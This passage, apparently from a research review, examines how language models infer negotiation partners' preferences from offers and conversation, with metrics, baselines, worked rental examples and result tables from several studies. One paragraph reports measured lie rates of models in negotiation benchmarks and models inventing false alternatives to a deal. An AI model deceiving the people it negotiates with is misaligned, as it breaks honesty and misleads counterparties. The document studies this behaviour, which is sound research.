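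Predicting choices is still useful because it works when nobody knows the partner's weights. Qiu and colleagues test models on 100 new sets of three flights after each round, using simulated users whose preferences the researchers know. Even the exact Bayesian calculation predicted only 81% of choices correctly after five rounds, so a model's score should be judged on a range from 33%, the rate for guessing, to 81% rather than 100%.

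None of these measures covers the reservation value, which needs a separate error measure. If the landlord's model takes the tenant's last offer as their limit, it estimates 0.65 when the truth is 0.4, an error of 0.25. An overestimate like this could make the landlord give away too much, and an equally large underestimate could make the tenant walk out, but the absolute error is the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues divide the error by the range of allowed prices, so a $1,000 mistake counts for less on a car than on a bicycle. They also average it with errors about the partner's urgency and bargaining stance, so the combined score doesn't show which of the three the model got wrong.

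The way researchers choose the true values can also make this test easier than it looks. Li and colleagues set every reservation value at 30% of the most a party could get. A model that always answered 30 out of 100 would have no error, even if it never read the conversation.

### What guessing would score

The same percentage can be good or poor depending on the number of issues:

| Issues | Top priority by chance | Exact order by chance |
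|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 17% (1 in 6) |
| 4 | 25% | 4% (1 in 24) |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8% (1 in 120) |

A model that names the top priority half the time does 2.5 times as well as chance when there are five issues, but only 1.5 times as well when there are three. Kendall's tau has the same chance average, 0, for any number of issues. But a random order of three issues gets a perfect tau one time in six, so a high tau from a few three-issue negotiations could easily be luck.

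Correcting for chance doesn't make studies fully comparable either, because the spacing of the weights matters. The points in the camping conversations correspond to weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Guessing equal weights, as one would with no information, gives a total error of 0.17, half the error for the tenant. An estimate with an error of 0.2 would therefore be better than that guess for the tenant but worse for the camper.

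When the preferences belong to real people, a fairer baseline than chance would be a guess based on what people typically want. Qiu and colleagues point out that most people like cheaper flights, so a model can beat the one-in-three chance rate without learning anything about the particular person.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

A landlord can use a shaky estimate safely if the model admits that it's shaky. One test of this is the Brier score, which Cui and Lin calculate from the probability a model gives to each of the six possible orders:

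Brier = (1/6) × Σ(pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability assigned to order *k*, and yₖ is 1 for the true order and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. Putting all the probability on the true order scores 0, putting it all on a wrong one scores 0.333, and spreading it evenly scores 5/36, or about 0.139. The posterior for the tenant after four offers, which puts 57% on the true weights, scores 0.05.

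Some researchers leave out the division by six, which raises the score for an even spread from 0.139 to 0.833. Cui and Lin use a different version for each of their two sets of negotiations, and warn that scores can't be compared between the sets.

A model can pick the correct order more often than chance and still have a poor Brier score. When Cui and Lin trained Llama-3.1-8B directly on the correct orders, the order it rated most likely was right 45% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. But its Brier score was 0.163, worse than if it had given every order the same probability, because it assigned too much probability to wrong answers.

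Comparing average confidence with average accuracy is simpler but can mislead, because the two averages can match even when the model is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the model's stated confidence averaged about 53%, and it named the right top priority about 54% of the time. But its confidence averaged 53.7% when it was right and 52.0% when it was wrong, so it gave the user almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

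### Getting at the model's estimate

All these measures need an estimate to score, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model, since it doesn't store one where researchers can look it up. Kuru and colleagues make the model fill in a form with a weight for every issue and a score for every option, and a program rejects the answer if anything is missing. Li and colleagues ask for a ranking, weights, a reservation value and a confidence rating.

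A model's estimate of a person's preferences depends on how researchers ask for it. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask Gemma 2 9B to rate the user's price preference from 1 (strongly prefers cheaper flights) to 5 (strongly prefers expensive ones). Reading the probability that the model gave to each digit produced better estimates than asking it to state the probabilities. Cui and Lin got probabilities from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by asking it five times and counting the answers. With this method, five matching answers count as complete certainty, which may explain some of the overconfidence they measured.

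In Li and colleagues' study, models from two families negotiated, but a single model answered every question afterwards, from the transcripts. Its answers show what a reader can infer from the conversation, which may differ from what the negotiators inferred while making their offers.

Researchers can read the reasoning that some models write before they reply, instead of asking them to state their partner's preferences. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, another language model read the reasoning of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 and listed each negotiator's inferences about its partner's preferences. An inference counted as correct if it named one of the partner's five most important features and the direction the partner preferred, such as a lower price.

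This method gives no weights and misses whatever the model knows but doesn't mention. Some negotiators received a list of their partner's priorities at the start, yet their measured accuracy still rose gradually because they mentioned each feature only when it became relevant. A similar rise in a negotiator who didn't receive the list could be mistaken for learning.

The third way is to infer the model's estimate from its recommendations. This is the closest to practical use, but it doesn't separate knowing the preferences from applying them. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the Bayesian program's estimate of the user's preferences, it recommended the right flight 38% of the time, compared with 37% without the estimate. The model had trouble using the estimate, which someone looking only at its recommendations could have mistaken for poor inference.

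The same study compared the models' recommendations with the flights that followed from their stated beliefs. Before extra training, the two agreed between 21% and 53% of the time for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For people doing the same task, they agreed 42% of the time, so people show this mismatch too. Choices based on the models' stated beliefs were usually better than the models' direct recommendations.

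One reason for the gap is that a model can produce its answer about the partner separately from its next move. Cui and Lin trained a model to write down its probabilities for the partner's preference order before acting. These estimates were reasonably accurate but had almost no influence on what the model did next. When Cui and Lin replaced them with certainty in the true order, the model's action changed on only 1.5% of turns, and with certainty in a wrong order, it changed on 1.8%.

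In a negotiation, an offer also may not show what a model has inferred, because the model is bargaining for its own side. A landlord's model that proposes a 24-month lease may have correctly inferred that the tenant wants 12 months. Cui and Lin checked whether the 70-billion-parameter model's offers fitted its stated ranking of the partner's priorities, and found a match on 31% of the turns with a clear offer. But they counted an offer as a match only if it was the split with the most points for both sides combined. A model bargaining only for its own points would often fail that test, however accurately it had inferred its partner's priorities.

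## How accurately do language models recover weights from offers alone?

Kuru and colleagues tested this most directly. They gave eight language models the offers that one side made in a simulated negotiation, with no conversation, and asked for that side's weights and option scores. The models did about as well as the basic frequency method, which estimates weights from how often each issue stays the same between offers. Averaged over five subjects, none of the models ranked the possible deals more accurately than that method did.

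### Four programs, five subjects

No people took part. The offers came from four negotiating programs that concede in ways the researchers consider typical of people:

- ConcederAgent opens with its favourite deal and gradually comes down.
- ParsCatAgent switches between several concession tactics as time passes and chooses its offers with a little randomness.
- ParsAgent is also slightly random, and uses a frequency-based model of its partner to look for deals that both sides might accept.
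- HybridAgent, which its makers designed for negotiating with people, also reacts to how its partner behaves.

The programs played 60 sessions of at most 20 rounds. They reached a deal in 37 sessions, after 10.4 rounds on average, and ran out of time in the other 23. Each session gave two inference tasks, one for each side, for a total of 120, or 24 per subject.

The paper's formula gives 30 sessions, not 60. Sixty would be right if every pair of programs met twice on each subject and swapped preferences the second time. In that case, the 120 tasks cover only ten different sets of true preferences, which is a narrow base for general claims about any model.

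| Subject | Possible deals | Issues | Options per issue | Opposition | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 240 | 4 | 3 to 5 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Holiday | 256 | 4 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Island | 256 | 8 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Energy | 625 | 4 | 5 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Fruit | 625 | 4 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Opposition is the average gap between what a deal is worth to one side and what it is worth to the other, so a higher number means more conflict. Car and Energy come from a competition for negotiating programs, and the other three come from experiments in which people negotiated with programs.

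The models had no extra training for the task. They received the offers, the time left at each offer, and the form for their estimates. Two baselines, the basic frequency method and the windowed version by Tunalı and colleagues, used the same offers.

### The results by subject

Each cell below gives Spearman's rho over all the deals (higher is better), then the root mean squared error in their utilities (lower is better).

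| Method | Car | Fruit | Energy | Holiday | Island | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 / 0.23 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.76 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 / 0.21 | 0.77 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.75 / 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.78 / 0.15 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.12 | 0.75 / 0.24 |
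| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.73 / 0.16 | 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.72 / 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.21 | 0.60 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 / 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.34 | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.26 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.72 / 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.29 |
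| Basic frequency | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.77 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.31 | 0.76 / 0.26 | 0.90 / 0.17 | 0.78 / 0.24 |
| Windowed frequency | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.83 / 0.18 | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.89 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 0.20 |

The models did best relative to the basic frequency method in Car, where o4-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the true one, compared with 0.71 for the frequency method. o4-mini put about 80% of pairs of deals in the right order (Kendall's tau of 0.61), and the frequency method about 76% (0.52). In Island, the frequency method's correlation was 0.90. Grok 3 came fairly close at 0.85, but GPT-4o reached only 0.60.

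For ordering, Kuru and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that language models generally outperform the baselines in most domains. Across 40 combinations of model and domain, the models beat the basic frequency method in 13, tied in 3 and lost in 24. Six of the wins came in Car and none in Island. With Island left out, three models beat the basic method on average, by at most 0.025.

The claim looks better if we count only the best model for each subject. That model beats both baselines in Car and Holiday, and ties with the windowed method in Fruit and Energy. But o4-mini, the best model in Car, was the worst of the eight in Holiday, and someone choosing a model for a negotiation has to choose before knowing which will be most accurate.

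The models were also less consistent than the frequency method. On Island, GPT-4o scored 0.60 ± 0.29, while the frequency method scored 0.90 ± 0.05. If the ± values are standard deviations, as seems likely, GPT-4o ordered the deals well in some sessions and very badly in others.

### Good order, poor numbers

The methods that valued the deals most accurately often weren't the ones that ordered them best. In Car, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error (0.13, against 0.23 for o4-mini) but ordered the deals less well than o4-mini (0.73 against 0.80). In Island, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error (0.12) but ordered the deals less well than either baseline. The windowed method had the second-best ordering there (0.89) but the highest error (0.30).

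Kuru and colleagues also say that both frequency methods have higher errors than the language models in most domains. This is only just true of the basic method, which had the higher error in 22 of the 40 comparisons. It doesn't fit the windowed method, which had a lower average error than five of the eight models. In Energy, the windowed method's error of 0.13 was the lowest of all, compared with 0.21 for the best models.

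The flat from the earlier sections shows how order and error can come apart, and how little it may take to reach a correlation of 0.8. Here are three ways to estimate what the 27 deals are worth to the tenant who made the four sincere offers:

| Estimate | Spearman's rho | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency method, using all four offers | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| First offer only, with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.23 |
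| 0.5 for every deal | undefined | 0.25 |

The first-offer estimate takes $1,400, 1 June and 12 months as the tenant's preferred options and values every other option at zero. It contains no information about the weights, but it orders the deals slightly better than counting does, because counting wrongly ranked 18 months as the tenant's favourite lease length. Its error is larger than counting's because it assigns no value to acceptable options such as $1,500.

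A language model might likewise score 0.8 mostly by spotting each side's favourite options. Kuru and colleagues asked the models for issue weights but scored only whole deals, so their results don't show how accurate the weights were.

They don't report what error a guess would give either. If the option scores in Energy are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every deal would give an error of 0.18 if the four issues had equal weights, and no more than about 0.35 whatever the weights were. DeepSeek R1's error was 0.39, so it may have done worse than a guess that ignored the offers.

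### Why counting does so well in Island

Kuru and colleagues suggest that in subjects like Island, a few issues often carry most of the value and partners behave in a more formulaic way. That would suit counting. For example, a partner might have eight issues, two weighing 0.35 each and six weighing 0.05 each, with two options per issue, scored 1 and 0. Any deal that gives up one of the big issues is worth at most 0.65 to this partner. As long as they demand more than that, every offer includes their favourite options on both big issues, while the small issues can vary. Counting picks up this pattern, and its mistakes about the small issues barely affect the order of the deals.

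Island also has only two options per issue, which helps isolate the weights. It has no middle option like the 18-month lease, where counting went wrong in the negotiation over the flat, and a partner's first offer normally shows which of the two options they prefer. That leaves little to infer except the weights, so Island is the closest the study comes to testing weights alone, and the models did worst there compared with counting.

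The study can't separate these explanations because Island is the only subject with two options per issue and also has the most conflict, and the paper doesn't report anyone's true weights.

When the weights are more even, a partner may concede first on almost any issue, so the first concession reveals less and scoring the options correctly matters more. A language model can use clues that counting ignores. It may infer that the first offer is probably the favourite, or that 18 months lies between 12 and 24. It might also infer from the options' names that people prefer a hotel to a hostel. Kuru and colleagues report no run with neutral labels, so it's unclear how much the names contributed to the models' success.

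The paper similarly argues that models win in "balanced" domains, but the balance score in its table does not measure how evenly a person weights the issues. *NegoLog*, by Doğru, Keskin and colleagues, describes the software that ran the sessions and defines the score as the average difference between the two sides' utilities over all possible deals. The score is zero when neither side has an overall advantage, even if each side cares about only one issue. By this measure, Island is perfectly balanced and Car is the least balanced of the five domains, which is the opposite of what the paper's claim requires.

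Kuru and colleagues support the claim with a decision tree fitted to their results, which has a separate rule for small, unbalanced domains to cover Car. They tested only five domains, and so only five combinations of size, conflict and balance, so many other rules would have fitted just as well.

### The prompt explains how to read the offers

The prompt included guidance on interpreting offers, so the models didn't have to work out what a concession means. According to this guidance, early offers reflect a partner's true ideals and later ones show concessions, issues that change less often matter more, and the timing of changes reveals the partner's strategy.

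These notes nearly restate the frequency method's assumptions, so the test measures how well a model applies a rule as well as how well it infers preferences. The advice was sound because the four programs mostly behave this way, but it would have misled a model facing the bluffing tenant, who held firm on the short lease and gave way on rent, the issue that mattered most to them.

Language models can find it much easier to apply a rule than to discover one. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on records of hide-and-seek games against programs whose beliefs and rules the researchers knew exactly. With the rules in the prompt, the model's predictions came within 0.001 of the correct probability at 96.3% of the test points. In a separate set of games without the rules, its estimates of what the opponent believed had more than twice the squared error of always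 answering 0.5. Hide-and-seek has two actions and no preferences to infer, so these results aren't evidence about issue weights, but they suggest that a model's score could fall a long way without the notes. Kuru and colleagues report results for only one prompt.

### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. As of early December 2026, searches had found no later test that gives a model only a history of offers and scores its estimate of the issue weights. A November paper on negotiating with people, *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), still cites Kuru and colleagues for this kind of inference. In the simulations by Konishi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the models could also read what the parties said, so those results don't measure inference from offers alone.

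The closest test of newer models comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose simulated partners bargain only over price and send messages with their offers. Some partners' messages reveal little, but the headline scores average over all partners. Thirteen models estimated the partner's reservation value, urgency and bargaining stance. Grok 4.20 had the lowest combined error (0.212) and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest (0.271). GPT-5.5 scored 0.228 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.229. GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, had a lower error than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.251, but was far worse at bargaining.

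The earlier results don't show a clear benefit from stronger models either. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered deals no better on average than the older and cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its errors were larger. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, had the worst average on both measures. Still, a current model that can run code could apply the frequency or Bayesian method itself instead of relying on its own reading of the offers, and should then do at least as well as the baselines.

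## Does reading the conversation improve the estimate?

Reading the conversation improves the estimate, though the measured gain is small. In simulated six-party talks that Konishi and colleagues ran on GPT-4.1, using what the parties said as well as what they offered cut the mean squared error of the estimates by 16%. Statements can clarify preferences that offers leave ambiguous, but they are also easier to fake.

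### What a remark can settle

The two tenants made the same four offers, so the offers alone couldn't show that one cared most about rent and the other about the move-in date. One honest sentence, such as "rent is my main worry", could reveal the difference.

A comparison, such as "I care more about the date than the length of the lease", gives less information about the top priority but shows which of two issues matters more. A reason can also show how the person values the options within an issue. A tenant whose current lease ends on 31 May would have to pay for a hotel from 1 June, so 15 June may be much worse for them than it would be if the value of a start date fell steadily between 1 June and 1 July.

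Many remarks are vaguer than they look. A tenant who says "The move-in date matters" could mean that the date is their top priority or only that it isn't trivial. The tenant may also be saying it because the landlord has just proposed July, since people talk about what is in dispute as well as what they value most.

### From a remark to a probability

Konishi and colleagues take Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian method, which updates its estimate from offers, and add a second update from the conversation. GPT-4.1 turns what each party says into signals, each with a target and a stance. The target is an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options, and the stance is "prefer" or "oppose". For example, "The move-in date matters" becomes a signal with the date as its target and "prefer" as its stance.

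The next step is to work out how likely each candidate tenant would be to say this. The method uses Luce's choice rule, which makes the probability of picking something proportional to its strength. Here the strengths are the issue weights:

P(prefers the date | candidate) = w_date / Σ wᵢ

A tenant who gives the date a weight of 0.3 would therefore produce this signal 30% of the time. The method multiplies this by the probability from the offer:

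P(candidate | offer, remark) ∝ P(offer | candidate) × P(remark | candidate) × P(candidate)

After the tenant's four sincere offers, the true weights had a probability of 57%. The same weights with date and lease swapped had 35%, and the candidate with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 had 8%. If the tenant now says that the date matters, these three probabilities are multiplied by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. They become 61%, 25% and 14% after the probabilities of all candidates are rescaled to sum to 1.

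The table shows how different remarks would affect the estimate after the same four offers. The comparison score is the date's weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

| What the tenant says | True order | Rent comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 92% |
| "The move-in date matters" | 61% | 86% |
| "The rent matters" | 59% | 95% |
| "The date matters more than the lease length" | 64% | 89% |
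| "The short lease is essential" (untrue) | 49% | 93% |

The honest remark about the date makes the true order more likely, but it also makes the model less sure that rent comes first, even though rent does come first. This is because Luce's rule most increases the probability of candidates who rank the date first, since they would mention it most often. The comparison helps more because the offers had not shown which issue came second. The remark "the rent matters" also helps distinguish the two tenants with identical offers, whose weights for rent are 0.5 and 0.2. It raises the probability of the first tenant from 50% to 71%, while further identical offers would leave it unchanged.

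The format loses some of what people say. It records both "I'd slightly prefer June" and "I can't move a day later" as "prefer". GPT-4.1 is prompted to give particular attention to the reasons a party offers for a deal, but a reason can affect the estimate only through its target and stance.

The formula also assumes that, for a given set of preferences, words and offers are independent evidence. But the prompt tells GPT-4.1 to include signals it can infer from the history of deals, even if the party never mentioned them, and to return at least one signal for every party. A single concession can then count twice, as an offer and as a remark, which would make the posterior too confident. Konishi and colleagues report the errors in the estimates but not whether the confidence was justified.

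### Six parties and a sports park

The talks concerned a planned harbour sports park. A developer, a tourism department, an environmental league, a labour union, neighbouring cities and a mayor had to settle five issues, including federal funding, jobs and ecological damage. Of the 720 possible deals, only three were good enough for all six parties. Each negotiation lasted up to 24 rounds, and each method had 500 runs.

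With five issues, the Bayesian methods used 120 orders of importance and 720 combinations of option scores, or 86,400 candidates if they paired every order with every combination. In a third method, GPT-4.1 estimated each party's score for every option directly, without using these candidates.

The table gives the mean squared error in the developer's estimates of the other five parties' option scores, so lower is better. Each party's best possible deal is worth 100 points, so someone who knew nothing about a party's preferences could assume each issue is worth up to 20 points and guess 10 for every option. The last column gives this guess's error against the true scores, which Konishi and colleagues publish.

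| Party | Offers and words | Offers only | GPT-4.1 directly | 10 for every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 159 | 112 | 167 | 125 |
| Cities | 217 | 232 | 238 | 262 |
| Union | 120 | 155 | 185 | 175 |
| Tourism department | 99 | 120 | 96 | 115 |
| Environmental league | 201 | 324 | 129 | 269 |
| Average | 159 | 189 | 163 | 189 |

On average, the offers-only method did no better than guessing 10 for everything. So the conversation improved on a very weak estimate, and it might add less to a good one. The offers may have counted for little because of σ, the allowance for partners who don't follow the concession schedule. Konishi and colleagues set σ to 1.0 but don't state the scale of the utilities. If the utilities run from 0 to 1, that allowance is so large that the offers would barely change the estimate. After the tenant's four offers, the probability of the true weights would still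 be 17%.

Reading the conversation improved the estimate for four of the five parties and made it clearly worse for the mayor. On average across the five parties, GPT-4.1's direct estimates of the scores were nearly as accurate as the combined method's. Excluding the environmental league, however, direct estimation had the highest average error of the three methods, at 172, compared with 155 for offers only and 149 for the combined method.

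The league is unusual because it cares about only two of the five issues. If the Bayesian methods turn rankings of the issues into weights as Hindriks and Tykhonov did, the five weights are always 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. At least 40% of the weight then goes to issues the league doesn't care about, whatever it offers or says. A language model that estimates the scores directly can give those issues zero.

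This may also help explain why direct estimation produced fewer agreements than offers only, despite its lower average error. When every party estimated the others' preferences, all six agreed in 62% of runs with the combined method, 56% with offers only and 32% with direct estimation. With no explicit estimates, they agreed in 37% of runs, so direct estimation appears to have made agreement somewhat less likely.

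Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did well because its accuracy was more even across the parties. That doesn't explain the gap between the other two methods, since the offers-only errors were the most uneven. The table also gives errors only for the developer's estimates. When the developer alone estimated preferences, the full-agreement rates were 46%, 45% and 40%, so most of the gap appeared only when the other five parties used the methods too. The paper doesn't report how accurate those parties' estimates were.

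The advantage of words over offers alone is less certain than the gap of 62% to 56% suggests. With 500 runs per method, a gap of that size is of borderline statistical significance. On the looser test, which requires agreement between at least five parties, including the two with a veto, offers alone did slightly better, at 92% to 89%.

All these results come from one scenario and one model. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, a replication of the benchmark behind the scenario, found limitations in how the benchmark detects leaked information. If parties sometimes reveal their private scores, their words would be more informative here than in a negotiation where people keep their scores private.

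### When the tenant isn't sincere

Konishi and colleagues assume that what parties say is broadly truthful, and they name bluffing as a limitation. In the rental example, if the tenant makes the four sincere offers but falsely claims that the short lease is essential, the probability of the true weights falls from 57% to 49%. Repeating the claim lowers that probability to 40%, and the candidate that swaps date and lease becomes the most probable, at 54%.

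The offers still limit the error, since the tenant would have to repeat the claim 12 times before a candidate with the lease ranked first became the most likely. But the method gives repetition too much weight, because Luce's rule treats each remark as a fresh choice of what to talk about, even though repeating a claim adds little new evidence.

Lies are more dangerous when the offers support them. Judging by the offers alone, there was already a 74% probability that the lease was the bluffing tenant's top priority. The tenant's claim that the lease is essential raises this to 84%. Comparing the claim with the offers wouldn't expose the bluff, because they agree.

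Such a comparison can still catch a tenant who says one thing and offers another. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) describes a negotiator for the camping task that asks early on what the partner wants most. It then checks whether its inferred priorities fit the partner's behaviour, and updates them as the partner says more. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that the partner's priorities are the reverse of its own. GPT-4o-mini handled this part, and the partners in the simulations were programs and language models. The main results measure points won, so they don't show how often the check catches a false claim.

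Konishi and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a reliability parameter that would give a party's words less influence when they don't fit its offers. A simple version reduces the effect of honest remarks as well as lies. Suppose the landlord's model averages Luce's probability with one third, the probability if the tenant were naming issues at random. The lie about the lease then lowers the probability of the true weights to 54% instead of 49%, and the honest remark about the date raises it to 59% instead of 61%.

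The right setting depends on how often partners lie, which varies a lot even between language models. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated in scenarios from business-school courses. The judged lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in the single or low double digits for xAI's models. These rates don't separate lies about priorities from other lies. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models invented alternatives to a deal, most of all o4-mini. A false alternative misleads the partner about the reservation value but may contain no information about the weights. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a competition for negotiating programs, rewards entrants both for the deal they reach and for misleading their opponent. Instructions that permit misrepresentation also matter, and a later section covers them.

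### Asking which of two issues matters more

*GENEGO*, a negotiating agent presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the conversation differently. It asks a language model a series of simple questions about the partner, each of the form "does A or B matter more to them?", and combines the answers with a Bradley–Terry model. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes this as a way to turn pairwise comparisons into a single scale. Each issue gets a positive strength *s*, and the probability that issue *i* wins against issue *j* is:

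P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

This has the same form as Luce's rule with only two options, a connection that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also makes. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the answers most likely.

Suppose the landlord's model answers 15 questions about each pair of issues. It picks rent over date 10 times, date over lease 10 times and rent over lease 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these answers exactly, so the order is rent, date, lease. The fit also works when the answers contradict each other. If the model picked rent over date, date over lease and lease over rent equally often, all three strengths would be equal.

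Scaled to sum to 1, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. These numbers resemble the tenant's weights, but they measure how consistently the reader picks one issue over another. Konishi and colleagues' formula uses the candidate weights as strengths and treats what the tenant chooses to mention as random, whereas a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a reader's answers treats those answers as random. If the tenant had clearly said that rent came first, the reader would pick rent all 15 times and rent's strength would grow without limit, even if rent were only slightly more important to the tenant. The method is therefore suited to finding the order of the tenant's priorities and how clear that order is, but not how much rent the tenant would pay for an earlier date.

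*GENEGO* reports recovering the partner's exact order of priorities on 82% of turns and the top priority on 97%. Its method estimates confidence by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and checking how much the result changes. Accuracy was 14% when confidence was low and 94% when it was high. This confidence estimate is much more useful than the stated confidence in Li and colleagues' study, which was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

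These percentages are hard to compare with others because the abstract omits the benchmark, the number of issues, the negotiating partners and the language model. *GENEGO* averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, against 19.1 for an agent that relied on a prompt alone. Scores of this size would fit the camping task, which has three issues and a maximum of 36 points, but that is a guess. If it's right, the 14% accuracy at low confidence is close to the 17% expected from random choice, so the agent's confidence was low when it had learned nothing about its partner's preferences.

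A language model's answer to a pairwise question can depend on which option comes first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that this makes it risky to feed raw answers into a Bradley–Terry model. If the landlord's model tends to pick the first option and every question names rent first, rent will look important whatever the tenant says. Bootstrapping wouldn't reveal the bias, because every resample would contain it. Asking each question in both orders would help. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) instead adds a term for presentation order to the formula it uses to infer a language model's own priorities from its choices.

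### Should the model estimate directly or supply evidence?

In both systems, the language model interprets the words and a formula produces the final estimate. The alternative is to have the model make the estimate itself. Cui and Lin compared several versions of the two approaches on the human camping conversations. They used the Brier score, on which giving the six orders equal probability scores 0.139.

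Asking an adapted Llama-3.1-8B model for the probabilities directly scored 0.163 (lower is better), and polling a 70-billion-parameter model five times scored 0.194. Both were worse than assigning equal probability to all six possible preference orders. A set of keyword rules scored 0.134. The best method, which scored 0.085, had the 8B model judge how well the whole conversation so far fitted each order, then turned these judgments into a posterior.

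The textbook method of judging each new utterance on its own and multiplying the results did badly. Its best score was 0.176, and it got worse as the conversation went on. Utterances often make sense only in context, and small errors in each judgment build up when multiplied. Konishi and colleagues also multiply evidence from one round to the next, but they give GPT-4.1 the chat history when it extracts the signals, which may protect their method from some of these problems.

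In Cui and Lin's experiment, the gain came mostly from making the model compare every possible order with the full conversation, and less from the multiplication. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) reports a similar result in a task without negotiation or conversation. The models had to infer which food a simulated diner preferred from how it moved between restaurants. For each possible preference, the model first estimated how likely each move would be, and then either a formula or the model itself calculated the posterior.

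The formula helped Mixtral and Gemma 2 but made no difference to GPT-4o. When the models had to give the posterior without these separate steps, none of their results correlated significantly with the correct answer.

Newer models need even less help with the arithmetic. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented classes of protein, the starting probability of each class and the exact probability of every test result. The models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 calculated the posterior almost exactly when they used it. When the calculation was too hard to do by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it by writing code. Filbry and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may no longer need the strict external procedures that earlier systems imposed.

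Their models were given the likelihood of each result under each hypothesis, but nobody can supply the landlord's model with how often a tenant who cares most about rent would say that the date matters. Luce's rule is weakest here, and a reasoning model that does the whole calculation itself still has to replace the rule with some assumption. Its assumption might be better, because it can take into account that the tenant was answering a question or has already said the same thing three times. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so the combined method's small lead over direct estimation (159 against 163) may not hold for current models.

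An explicit estimate still has practical advantages. Filbry and colleagues found that models often gave incompatible probabilities when asked related questions in separate chats, but did so far less often within one chat. They recommend keeping a written record of the model's beliefs, to keep the probabilities consistent between conversations and let people inspect them. In a negotiation, such a record would also let the landlord see how much of the estimate depends on the tenant's own claims, and recalculate it without the claim about the lease.

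## Do models learn more from each further choice, and can they be trained to?

The language models that Qiu and colleagues tested learned little from watching the same simulated user make repeated choices. After seeing five choices, Gemma 2 9B predicted new choices no better than it had after seeing one. Training it for about an hour on the guesses of an exact Bayesian reasoner doubled its accuracy.

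The task is recommending flights, not negotiating. The user wants good recommendations and has no reason to mislead the model, so the task isolates one skill a negotiator needs, combining evidence from several choices. A model that can't do this with an honest user is unlikely to do it with a tenant who may be bluffing.

### Five rounds, three flights

In each round, the model sees three flights and recommends one. The user then tells it which flight they wanted. Every flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, each converted to a value *x* from 0 to 1. A simulated user has a number θ for each of these four features, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They always choose the flight with the highest total:

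U(flight) = Σ θᵢ × xᵢ

The size of θ works like an issue weight, and its sign gives the direction of the preference. A θ of −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. The five values and four features allow 625 combinations, or 624 users after leaving out the one with no preferences. These users have only 544 distinct patterns of choice, because doubling all of a user's values doesn't change their choices.

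The Bayesian reasoner starts with all 624 users equally likely and rules out everyone who would have chosen a different flight. It then averages the preferences of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest on that average.

Here are three sets of flights from the study. The user strongly prefers to leave early, weakly prefers a short flight, and doesn't care about stops or price.

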